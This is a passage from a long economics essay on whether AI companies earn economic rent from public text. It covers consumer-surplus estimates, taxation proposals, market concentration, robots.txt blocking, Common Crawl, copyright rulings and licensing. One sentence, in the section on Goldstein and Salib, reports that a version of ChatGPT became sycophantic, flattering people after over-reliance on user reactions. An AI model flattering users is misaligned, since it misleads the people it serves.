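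Nordhaus's figure is an average, so it doesn't show how much of the gain from AI goes to the companies that develop it. In weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public, nearly all the gain goes to users, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of it. Productivity statistics also don't show who deserves credit for growth, and some of the growth Nordhaus measured came from government-funded research. Alperovitz and Daly treated the unexplained part of growth as a gift from earlier generations, while Boudreaux treats much the same thing as a gift from entrepreneurs.

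Even a small share of an invention's value can include economic rent. Suppose an invention is worth $10 trillion to society and its makers would have developed it for $50 billion. If they keep 2.2 percent of its value, they receive $220 billion, of which $170 billion is rent.

Nordhaus used his estimate to question the technology boom of the late 1990s. The value of computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. That rise would have made sense if they could keep 90 percent of the gains from their innovations. At the historical rate, they could have kept only about $400 billion.

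The same check applies to AI. The People's Policy Project's estimate of what Sanders's half share would be worth implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and a separated Gemini business were together worth more than $2 trillion in June 2026. If all that value were innovation profit, and the companies kept 2.2 percent of the benefits, AI would need to be worth about $90 trillion to society, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. Investors who paid those prices must have expected benefits on that scale, or expected the companies to keep an unusually large share of them, and Boudreaux's defence doesn't cover the second possibility.

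### What users gain from AI so far

In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in roughly $7 billion from it in the United States.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user would need $124.50 a month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, against $116 billion in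 2025. The four companies' worldwide revenue from consumers in 2025 was about $14.2 billion.

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the estimates, gives the newest figure, $183 billion for July 2026. Value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the increase came from new users.

A minority of users account for most of the total. The median user would have given up AI for $11.40 a month, and if everyone valued it at that level, the total would be only about $16 billion. The researchers capped valuations at $500, although 12 percent of people refused that much, so the average could be higher. But the offers were hypothetical, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson also co-founded an AI consulting firm, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*.

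People who mainly used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude didn't differ significantly in how much they valued AI, and those who used several tools didn't value it more. The researchers suggest that users may find the tools easy to substitute for one another. If so, competition should keep prices low.

But R Street describes the leading laboratories as losing money while they cut prices to compete with each other and with cheaper Chinese models. Some of the $183 billion may therefore come from investors who hope the laboratories can raise prices later. The surplus reflects how the gains were divided in 2026, and a company that outlasts its rivals could keep a larger share.

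### What critics of a public claim propose instead

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that the tax system already takes a share of unusually high profits. American companies pay 21 percent tax on their profits, and shareholders pay up to 23.8 percent on what remains when they receive dividends or sell shares at a gain. The combined rate can reach about 40 percent. He thinks a good tax would exempt the normal return and tax anything above it at the same rate as wages, which is close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend. He doesn't deny that AI companies could earn profits above the normal return, but he thinks governments need no new tax to tax them.

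Michel's figure applies only once there are profits to tax and shareholders who sell. The owners of OpenAI and Anthropic became enormously rich on paper while the companies were still losing money, and a founder who never sells may not pay tax on the gain for decades. Michel could reply that the tax is only delayed, but he accepts that the current system needs changes before it fully taxes such returns.

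A writer at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, argues that thousands of other businesses benefit from what the leading AI companies invest, so discouraging founders and investors could shrink "the very source of wealth policymakers hope to share". This is a good reason to be careful about the size of a levy, but it doesn't show that every levy would do harm, because a levy on economic rent alone would not. Sanders's levy is also a one-time tax on existing companies, so it would discourage investment only if people expected another one.

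*Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that ordinary Americans already share in the gains from AI, citing better breast cancer detection and an 11 percent rise over a year in the average workplace retirement account. But those accounts hold many kinds of companies, and in June 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public, so most savers owned them only indirectly, through shareholders such as Microsoft and Amazon. Another article from the Cato Institute (2026) warns that public stakes could turn AI policy into "a vehicle for state control", which is an objection to Sanders's remedy and does not address the claim behind it.

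### How large a prize was needed

A normal return on every venture, including the failures, doesn't obviously justify valuations in the trillions. At 10 percent a year, investors would have had to put in about $1.2 trillion in 2021 to have $2 trillion in mid-2026, and more if they had invested later. By 2021, when Anthropic was a few months old, investors had spent nowhere near that much on language models, even counting the failures.

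Defenders can answer that a valuation is only a forecast. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models how a country could tax AI rents held abroad, acknowledges that it assumes those rents exist. The laboratories lose money today, and competition could reduce the margins they hope for. Moreover, someone who bought shares in 2021 may have gained a great deal of rent, but someone who bought at the 2026 price has already paid for the expected rent and can expect only a normal return. A levy on the shares would make the later buyer pay for the earlier buyer's gain.

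OpenAI's funding history offers some evidence about whether investors would have accepted less. Its first outside investors agreed in 2019 to cap their returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the company's non-profit parent. So they didn't need the prospect of unlimited returns to invest, although 100 times is a very large return. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, after it had begun raising far larger sums.

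Schumpeter's remark about optimism also weakens the argument from incentives. In the earlier example of five ventures, with a $60 billion prize and a levy of half the winner's profit, suppose everyone involved thought their own chance of winning was one in two. Each venture would expect $17.5 billion back from its $10 billion, almost 12 percent a year, and would go ahead. Together they would lose $15 billion. The levy would raise $25 billion without stopping any investment, at least until investors learned their real chances. That might be good for the public, but it's hard to call it fair to people who lost money on average.

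Luck and timing also complicate this view, because several companies released comparable models within about a year of one another. Without the leader, users would probably have had a similar product a little later. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion a year to its users and a competitor would have released an equally good one six months afterwards. The leader then contributed $50 billion, not the whole value of the technology. But the competitors were also pursuing large profits, and without that prospect there might have been nobody six months behind.

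The writer Dror Poleg takes a middle position in *How to Tax AI Profits*. He argues that AI loosens the link between effort and reward further than earlier technologies did, and that the United States should treat innovation the way Norway treats oil, by encouraging exploration, celebrating success and saving part of the windfall. He would put a share of the taxes on capital gains, company profits and stock market listings into a permanent fund, without nationalising any company. R Street's objection to the oil comparison applies here only if the taxes are high enough to discourage innovation. Norway faces the same problem with oil, and addresses it by letting companies deduct the cost of unsuccessful exploration.

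## The view that the rents come from scarce chips, scale and market power

Some economists and lawyers agree with Sanders that AI companies may earn rent, but they think a company earns it by controlling something its rivals can't get, such as chips, private data or a technical lead. They think companies earn no rent from an input open to everyone, and most public text is neither scarce nor under one party's control. Norway, by contrast, earns money from its oil because oil is scarce and the state controls it.

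### Who gets the $40

Suppose a company makes an AI product from free public text. Each unit is worth $100 to its buyer and costs $60 to supply, including a normal return. That leaves $40 for someone to gain.

If only one company sells the product, it can charge $100 and keep the $40 above cost. If a second company uses the same text to make an identical product at the same cost, the two undercut each other until the price reaches $60, and the user gains the $40. Now suppose there are only enough chips to make one unit. Each company will bid up to $40 above the ordinary price for the chips, because it can still sell the unit for $100. The owner of the chips gets the $40, and the winning bidder earns only its normal return.

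The text was the same each time and nobody paid for it, so it can't explain why the money went to different people. Ricardo used the same reasoning to explain why brewers pay nothing for air and water. If one publisher owned all the text and could refuse to license it, that publisher could demand some of the $40, even though copying the text would still cost nothing.

Common inputs such as the text help determine the size of the surplus, but scarcity determines who gets it. If better text made the product worth $120, the chip owner would get $60 instead of $40.

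### When training is expensive

The example assumes that every unit costs the same to supply, but an AI company spends a large sum on training before it sells anything, and then a little more each time someone uses the model. Suppose training costs $1 billion, running the model costs $10 per user, and there are 20 million users. A single company's cost is then $60 per user, of which $50 pays for training. If a second company trains an equally good model and takes half the users, each company spreads its own $1 billion training cost over 10 million users. The cost rises to $110 per user, which is more than anyone will pay.

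A price war would make things worse. Once both companies have trained their models, each gains by undercutting the other at any price above $10, so neither recovers the billion dollars it spent on training. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the same point with two ping-pong ball factories, either of which could supply the whole world. Companies can survive only if prices stay above running costs, so at least part of that margin is quasi-rent.

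The table shows how many equal-sized companies could cover their costs if they all charged $100.

| Cost of training | Users | Cost per user with one company | Most companies that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 million | $60 | 1 |
| $1 billion | 100 million | $20 | 9 |
| $5 billion | 100 million | $60 | 1 |
| $5 billion | 500 million | $20 | 9 |

Much of the disagreement about whether AI will become a monopoly is about whether training costs will grow faster than demand for AI.

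### How competition could give way to monopoly

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, set out the main reasons to expect concentration. Anton Korinek also wrote, with Lockwood, the paper on taxing rent, and Jai Vipra compared AI with the enclosure of common land. Vipra's two arguments are compatible, since scarcity can explain which company gets the money and the harm to workers explains why it owes them some of it.

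They did not find a monopoly. In their first draft, in September 2023, they described OpenAI's GPT-4 as far ahead of the market. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users vote between two answers. OpenAI's best model had only a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth-placed laboratory's on a given request. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs.

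Their worry comes from what happened to online platforms in the 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly rents. The hope of those rents was what had attracted so many entrants. Korinek and Vipra identify several forces that could do the same to AI:

- **Compute.** Spending on compute to train leading models grew about threefold a year over 15 years, or nearly tenfold every two years. Unless demand keeps up, the market can support fewer and fewer companies. One model can also serve many trades, from copyediting to health advice, so a company that has paid for training can enter a new market cheaply.
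- **Data.** High-quality public text is running out, which favours companies that own large private collections of emails, searches and videos.
- **Talent.** Skilled researchers want to work where the chips are, so a new company has to pay extra to attract them. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next generation.
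- **Users.** People tend to stay with the product they know, and what they type can help to improve it. Korinek and Vipra think this matters less than it did for social networks, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins.
- **AI that speeds up AI research.** A laboratory with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. In 2024, AI already wrote more than a quarter of new code at Google, and AI's share of the work has grown a great deal since.

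Using internal models to speed up research could produce the largest rents. Suppose two laboratories would each need 12 months to build their next model without such help. If one has internal models that speed up its work by 30 percent and the other has models that speed it up by 10 percent, the leader finishes in about nine months and its rival in about eleven. If the better model then gives the leader an even larger speed-up, the gap widens with each generation. But this happens only if research doesn't get harder too quickly and the leader keeps its best models to itself, since selling them to everyone would give its rivals the same help.

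Korinek and Vipra also worry about companies that own several links in the supply chain. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models, so it could have harmed OpenAI by restricting OpenAI's access to compute. They accept that such integration can help customers, because a single company adds one markup instead of the two that separate companies would add.

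### Data that rivals can't buy

Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the markets for training data, input data and AI predictions. Training data mainly affects whether a new company can enter. Input data is the current information a system needs for each prediction, such as today's demand for a product. It affects how well companies compete once they have entered. Gans concludes that market power will last unless companies can buy data from each other.

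A company may refuse to sell a copy of its data even though data is non-rival, as the $40 example shows. Suppose the company owns the only data good enough to make the product, and so earns $40 a unit. If it sells a copy to a competitor, the two will bid the price down to $60 and neither will earn more than a normal return. The competitor therefore has no reason to pay for the data, and the owner would need $40 a unit to make up for its loss. They can't agree on a price, although the copy costs nothing to make and users would gain $40 a unit.

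Data can therefore earn rent only when its owner can keep it from competitors. This part of the theory applies to customers' conversations and private collections, but not to an encyclopedia that anyone can download. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe how laboratories are now buying such private collections as they exhaust public data.

Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that developers can already get training data from free collections or buy it, so data doesn't currently keep anyone out. Alden Abbott adds in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) that competition law should target only barriers that last. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, objects that regulators miss the harm when they look at one market at a time, because large technology companies use data across search, advertising and office software. If so, a start-up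 could buy all the text it needs and still lack what its competitors learn from their other businesses.

### Control of the means of prediction

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, is more concerned with control than with income. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), he defines AI as a system that maximizes some measurable goal and argues that whoever controls data, compute, expertise and energy gets to choose the goal.

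He explains the concentration of control with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's errors to the resources used to train it. In a formula that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the error is

E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict language perfectly. Halving the second term takes a model about 7.7 times as large, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text. Companies concluded from such formulas that they could improve their models reliably by spending far more. Kasy argues that the resulting race made it impossible for universities and other non-commercial groups to compete.

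Kasy wants the people whom AI systems affect to help choose the systems' goals, for example through assemblies picked by lot, like juries. Stronger competition or payments for data would not satisfy him. He gives the example of a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from people's medical records. Even if it protects the privacy of everyone who shares their records, it can use the pattern to refuse cover to others who shared nothing, and competing insurers could do the same. Someone could accept this argument even if no AI company earned any rent.

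### The case that AI is not a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two could. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, deny that AI is one. They are mainly answering the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who want the government to consider regulating AI companies like utilities.

Their most direct evidence is that companies compete hard today. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model at some point. Later data in *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, supports them. The number of developers offering the best model at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and each usually kept that position for only a few months. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by nearly 80 percent between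 January 2024 and April 2026. However, Korinek and Vipra would also expect this in the years before most competitors give up. The OECD also notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so a customer's bill can rise while the price per token falls.

Goldstein and Salib next compare training costs with sales. By their rough figures, GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train, serving users may cost about $5 billion a year, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. That makes training a small part of the total, as in the second row of the table. But estimates of training costs usually leave out experiments and failed runs. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the companies lose money, and attribute the losses mostly to research and growth. If a company has to keep doing that research to stay in the market, the research is also a fixed cost, and fewer companies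 can afford it.

Goldstein and Salib's strongest argument is that a competitor can match a leading model cheaply if it waits. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model costs about $350 million a year later and $125 million after two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3. That model was better than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Critics said that DeepSeek's figure left out its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now build on that research.

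The scaling laws that Kasy describes also help followers, because a company that accepts slightly more errors can spend far less. Goldstein and Salib compare this to railways, where the first company could not have kept its monopoly for long if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. An AI company can charge a monopoly price only for things its model can do that free models cannot.

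Low-cost followers threaten the leader less if it uses its lead to get further ahead, as Korinek and Vipra fear. Customers may also care most about the tasks that only the best model can do. And followers keep prices down partly because some of them give their models away, which they could stop doing.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that companies with more users will build better models. Laboratories now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from the attempts that succeed. This depends much more on well-designed problems and practice environments than on records of what users typed. In 2025, OpenAI found that relying too much on users' reactions had made a version of ChatGPT flatter people. Gans's work gives Goldstein and Salib some support. Korinek and Vipra cite him as showing that learning from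 users can favour companies that are behind, if each extra piece of data adds much less than the one before.

But a company can lock in its customers without learning anything from them that improves the model. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that business customers complain about the high cost of switching. It also argues that a company that knows more about a person can serve that person better. Switching costs and knowledge of the customer both give a company some freedom to raise prices, even if a competitor's model is just as good.

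Finally, Goldstein and Salib point out that AI products differ. One user may prefer Claude for writing code and another ChatGPT for mathematics, and some will pay for both. This makes a single monopoly less likely, but it lets each company charge more than it could if the products were identical. If a user values one product at $100 and its competitor at $90, the first company can charge almost $10 more than the second without losing that user. The extra revenue can help companies repay their training costs, and anything beyond that is rent.

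To show how little the companies might keep, Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies each have $10 trillion of revenue, but competition holds their profits to 1 percent of revenue, or $100 billion each. That would be a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profits are today. They accept that the gains might instead go to a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain, such as TSMC or ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. They don't predict whether such companies will keep their position, since AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia. So even if they are right about AI models, other companies in the supply chain may still earn large rents, as the chip owner did in the example.

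### Dissolving a rent instead of taxing it

If market power causes the rent, the government may be able to remove the rent instead of taking a share of it. Suppose ten people value a product at $100, five others value it at $80, and each unit costs $60. A monopolist earns $400 by charging $100, but only $300 by charging $80 and selling to everyone, so it charges $100. A 50 percent tax on its rent raises $200 but doesn't change the most profitable price, so five people still go without something they value at more than it costs. If competition brings the price down to $60 instead, the first ten people gain $400 in total and the other five gain $100, so the total gain rises from $400 to $500.

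Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could require companies to share some data and research findings, and set common technical standards so that customers can switch easily. They also suggest that regulators could examine exclusive deals between cloud providers and AI companies as carefully as they examine mergers. If AI models become as essential as electricity, the law could require companies to serve all customers on equal terms. The OECD gives similar advice, and warns that acting early may hamper innovation while acting late may leave regulators unable to undo the concentration. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a commentary from advocates of land taxation, points out that nearly all of Korinek and Vipra's remedies would remove rents and that none would collect them for the public.

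These measures have drawbacks. Sharing data can conflict with privacy law. Korinek and Vipra warn that strong competition may tempt laboratories to neglect safety, and that governments may have to stop companies from openly releasing very capable models that are dangerous. Competition can also remove the reward for innovation. Goldstein and Salib cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is greatest when companies face some competition but can still profit from a lead. Goldstein and Salib think the market may already be close to that point, so they advise doing nothing about market power for now. They want the gains from AI to be widely shared in the long run, but through ordinary regulation and taxes.

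Competition policy works least well when chips are physically scarce, because regulators can't produce more of them and someone will collect the scarcity rent until factories catch up with demand. Regulators can do more if a chip maker is holding back supply or favouring certain customers. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) recommends that authorities watch these markets closely and use both enforcement and advocacy.

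### Why the text was free and the chips were not

People who see AI profits as a return on shared knowledge can accept the arithmetic and still object to the conclusion. They can argue that the $40 exists only because the text makes the product useful, and that the chip owner can collect it because the law protects ownership of chips but lets companies read public text for free. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, the Victorian economist John Stuart Mill described the receiver of rent as someone who holds exclusive power over a natural resource "by the arrangements of society". On this reading, free access to public text is also a social arrangement, and it lets the owners of scarce things profit from everyone's work.

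If writers could act together and refuse to let anyone train on their text, neither they nor the chip owner could earn the $40 alone. They would have to bargain, and might agree on $20 each. In the original example, the text contributes to the $40 but earns nothing because writers have no such power.

This is a good answer to the claim that a price of zero shows writers deserve nothing. But it depends on writers acting as one. If each writer could refuse separately, each could hold out for a large share, and the product might never be made. Free access also benefited the public by letting the second seller enter and bring the price down to $60.

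Some critics go further and call the profits themselves rent on unpaid work. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argues that people who use online platforms build up the owners' capital for free. Norris and Espinosa reject this argument from the left in *A Marxian Political Economy of Big Tech and AI*. For Marx, rent was a payment for something nobody made, such as land, whereas people made the software and the data centres. They attribute the profits mainly to the labour of the industry's own workers.

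A charge on companies for using public text would not always fall on whoever earns the rent. Suppose the government charges $5 a unit. If chips are scarce, the companies can offer only $35 above the ordinary price for them instead of $40, so the chip owner earns $5 less. If two sellers have already competed the price to users down to $60, there is no rent to take, so the price rises to $65 and users pay the charge.

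## Whether public text is open to every company on the same terms

In the $40 example, the price fell to $60 because a second seller could train for free on the same text as the first. If the second seller had arrived later and been unable to get the text, the first could have kept charging more than $60. The claim that public text earns AI companies no rent therefore depends on whether later entrants can still get it.

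### How many websites have closed

Website owners state their wishes about crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, in a file called robots.txt. They can use it to disallow every crawler or only named ones, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Crawlers can ignore the file, although those of the major search engines obey it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked the robots.txt files of 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three widely used training collections. In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the text came from sites that completely shut out at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest sites it rose from less than 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, and among large news sites from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent. These figures overstate what any single company lost, because they count a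 site as closed if it shut out even one crawler.

The losses also differed by company. On the largest sites in one of the collections, owners barred OpenAI, the market leader, from 25.9 percent of the text and Anthropic from 13.3 percent. They barred Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer that few website owners had heard of, from only 4.9 percent.

Newer surveys count websites instead of text, so they don't show directly how much more text has been closed to crawlers. Thunderbit, which sells web-scraping software, found in 2026 that 20.3 percent of a sample of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked at least one AI crawler. Among news sites the figure was 47 percent, ranging from 88 percent in Germany to zero in Russia. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new way for sites to state terms of access, GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often refuse by name and also the one they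 most often welcome by name.

Newcomers may since have lost the advantage of being obscure. Cloudflare, whose network carries more than 20 percent of the web, now blocks AI training crawlers by default on all new domains, as Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear describe in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Because Cloudflare can refuse the connection, a crawler can't simply ignore the owner's wishes. Companies that collected a site's pages before it blocked crawlers still have them.

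### Google's search crawler

Google has a different advantage because its crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both search and AI. Publishers can block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and lose little, but if they block Googlebot, they disappear from Google's search results.

In *Google's AI advantage*, Palmieri and Hufnagel report that over two months Googlebot reached 1.76 times as many pages on Cloudflare's network as GPTBot did, and 167 times as many as AI search company Perplexity's crawler. Nearly seven times as many Cloudflare customers blocked crawlers such as GPTBot as blocked Google's and Microsoft's search crawlers. Cloudflare has an interest in these findings, since it sells blocking tools and wants regulators to make Google split its crawler in two. The page counts also depend on how much each company tries to collect. But the difference in blocking is what one would expect if publishers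 would lose too much by blocking Google.

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has tried to remove this advantage. Google already let sites keep their pages out of training for AI products outside search. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers also withhold their pages from AI features in search, including the training of the models behind them, and forbids it to rank publishers lower for doing so. The CMA rejected separate crawlers as too costly.

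The new rule doesn't require Google to remove text that is already in its models, because Google said removing it would not be feasible. So a publisher who opts out in 2027 stops Google from learning from new articles, but Google keeps what it learned from the old ones. The regulator expected little loss of quality, partly because Google already has a large index of the web.

### What anyone can still download

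Free collections are the main reason to think latecomers can catch up. Common Crawl released an archive of 2.16 billion pages in October 2026, and its older archives go back to 2008. A new company can download news articles from 2019 without asking the newspapers, even if they now block every crawler. Common Crawl made up 60 percent of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, according to a New York Times lawsuit quoted in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026).

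Many sites refuse to let Common Crawl collect their text. Thunderbit found that sites block its crawler more often than any other, and Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) counts 12 sites that refuse it for each one that invites it, compared with 5 to 1 for GPTBot. More than 900 news sites have joined Common Crawl's opt-out registry through a single trade association. In June 2026, another association demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete those it already has. Common Crawl says it responds to removal requests but can't edit an archive file after publishing it.

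Deleting Common Crawl's archive would hurt latecomers most. OpenAI doesn't need Common Crawl to keep old articles available if it has its own copies, but a company founded in 2027 would have no other free source for many of them. The publishers have a reasonable complaint about unpaid use of their work, but if they win, text that was open to everyone becomes a private asset of the companies that downloaded it in time. The British regulator let Google keep using open datasets because anyone can use them, and that reasoning holds only while the datasets remain available.

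### Exclusive deals and private data

Few owners of text sell it to only one buyer. Reddit sells access to both Google and OpenAI, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most data licences are non-exclusive. They treat News Corp's agreement with OpenAI as an exception, an exclusive deal for which the publisher could charge more. Many deals are secret, so their list may miss other exclusive ones.

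Exclusive deals are rare, which suggests that no single archive is essential. In the $40 example, a company would pay up to $40 a unit to be the only user of text that its product couldn't do without, but much less if a competitor could buy the same text. So if buyers thought one newspaper's archive was essential, exclusive deals would be common.

Exclusivity is more common where the owner of the data also builds AI models. Radsch cites X, which shares its users' posts with Elon Musk's xAI while restricting other developers, and YouTube, whose owner Google trains on its videos but tells other companies that training on them would break YouTube's terms. Such an owner has a reason to refuse even a good price, because selling the data would strengthen a competitor.

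Chatbot conversations also differ from public text in who can learn from them. A published article gives every company the same information, but if a programmer asks a chatbot to fix some code, rejects the first answer and accepts the second, only that chatbot's maker learns which answer worked. A competitor can't recover the exchange from the web, and a company with no users has no such records. These records also fit the product better than public text. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the text on the web doesn't match what people use chatbots for.

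Radsch adds that such records keep arriving, so the company that has them can keep improving its products while a collection of old text goes out of date. How long this advantage lasts is less clear, because many people use several chatbots and each extra conversation may improve a model less than the one before.

### What the courts have allowed

American law has so far left most text open for training, on conditions that rich companies can meet more easily. Two federal judges in California ruled on generative AI in June 2025, and the one in the Anthropic case would let a new company train on a book if it bought one copy. At $15 each, 500,000 books would cost $7.5 million before scanning, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

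The other judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had not produced good evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He also wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Neither decision binds other judges, so a new company takes a risk by relying on them. Anthropic could afford to settle for $1.5 billion, but a start-up facing the same claim would probably go bankrupt.

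ROSS Intelligence, a small company, trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write for court opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw research service, sued. ROSS shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). It lost the appeal in September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the use was unfair because ROSS aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

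Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports that the court heard that Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence. A company that owns text can thus keep it from would-be competitors, which is the problem Gans described with data markets. Thomson Reuters replied that ROSS already had the court opinions and could have built its tool from those. If so, ROSS had the same public text as everyone else and was denied only the summaries that Westlaw's editors had added.

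The decision may not apply to chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court took care to say this was not a generative AI case. The lawyer Kevin Madigan, writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks the reasoning should worry chatbot makers anyway (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Madigan's argument is stronger where a chatbot replaces a visit to a news site, since that comes close to direct competition.

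The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026. The remedy may matter as much as the verdict. If OpenAI loses but only has to pay damages, it keeps its models, and later companies have to buy licences before they can train theirs. The New York Times has also asked the court to order the destruction of models and datasets that contain its articles.

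### How compulsory licences can help the first company

A law that requires AI companies to pay for text could protect existing companies from competition. Suppose the product that is worth $100 to its buyer and costs $60 to supply comes from a company that trained its model while text was free. A new law then requires anyone who trains a model to pay licence fees of $15 a unit, which raises a newcomer's cost to $75. The first company can charge just under $75, and the newcomer stays out. Buyers pay almost $15 more than they would if newcomers could also train on free text, and the first company keeps that money as rent. Authors get nothing, because the first company doesn't owe the fee and no newcomer enters.

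Lawyers call this kind of exemption grandfathering. Existing users keep the old terms after the rules change for everyone else. If the law instead charged for every model in use, no matter when it was trained, both companies would have costs of $75. Competition would bring the price down to that level, and the authors would receive their $15 a unit.

The advantage fades if the first company has to pay the fee when it trains its next model, because the best models lead for only a few months. It lasts much longer if the barrier is access rather than price. A company with old copies of a website that has since closed can keep training on them, but a newcomer can't buy them if the owner won't sell.

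For a small company, whether the fee is flat or a share of revenue matters more than its size. A flat fee of $2 billion to license all the text a model needs would cost $20 per user for a company with 100 million users, but $200 per user for one with 10 million, twice what the product is worth. A fee set as a share of revenue would avoid this.

### Do newcomers fall behind?

Newcomers have so far had little trouble matching the early companies' models, which suggests that the early companies' text isn't a large advantage. xAI and DeepSeek built competitive models despite starting late, and the best models with freely downloadable weights are only months behind the leading ones.

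These examples don't prove that access is equal. xAI had the posts on X, which others couldn't use. Some developers may have ignored robots.txt or trained on pirated books, and a Chinese company has less to fear from American courts. If so, the market looks open partly because some companies break the rules, and stricter enforcement would close it to the companies that obey them.

Newcomers can also learn from the leaders' models instead of the original text. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. In 2023, Stanford researchers paid less than $500 for 52,000 exercises and answers generated by an OpenAI model. They used these to turn a small Meta model into an assistant that performed about as well as OpenAI's in a brief comparison. This got around the leader's advantage in knowing what good answers look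 like. But Meta had already trained the small model on a trillion tokens of mostly public text, so distillation reduced the need for private data without reducing the need for public text. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think generated data can't fully replace real data for unusual cases and new subjects.

### When free text would earn a rent

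A company earns rent from text it got for free only if competitors can't get that text or an adequate substitute, and customers will pay more for a model trained on it. Old web pages don't meet these conditions while Common Crawl offers many of them to everyone, but they could if publishers got the archives deleted or if new laws charged only for future training. Google's access to new pages comes closer, though it will earn a rent only if fresh text improves a model enough that customers will pay more for it. Users' conversations come closest, but people gave those to a particular company, so they are weak support for the claim that AI profits are a return on humanity's shared writing.

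The rent cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest way around the barrier. If the newcomer in the licensing example could get equally good training material for $5 a unit by distilling an existing model, the newcomer's cost would be $65 a unit instead of $75, and the first company could keep less than $5 of rent on each unit instead of nearly $15.

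## How much of a model's value comes from public text

Sanders's argument starts from the claim that AI models get their value from what people wrote. But neither the text nor the laboratories could produce that value without the other, so there is more than one correct way to measure how much each contributed.

### Dividing 100 between the text and the laboratories

Suppose one laboratory and the public text together produce a model worth 100, and neither produces any value alone. The marginal contribution of the text, meaning the value that would be lost without it, is 100. The laboratory's is also 100, so the two contributions add up to 200, twice the model's value.

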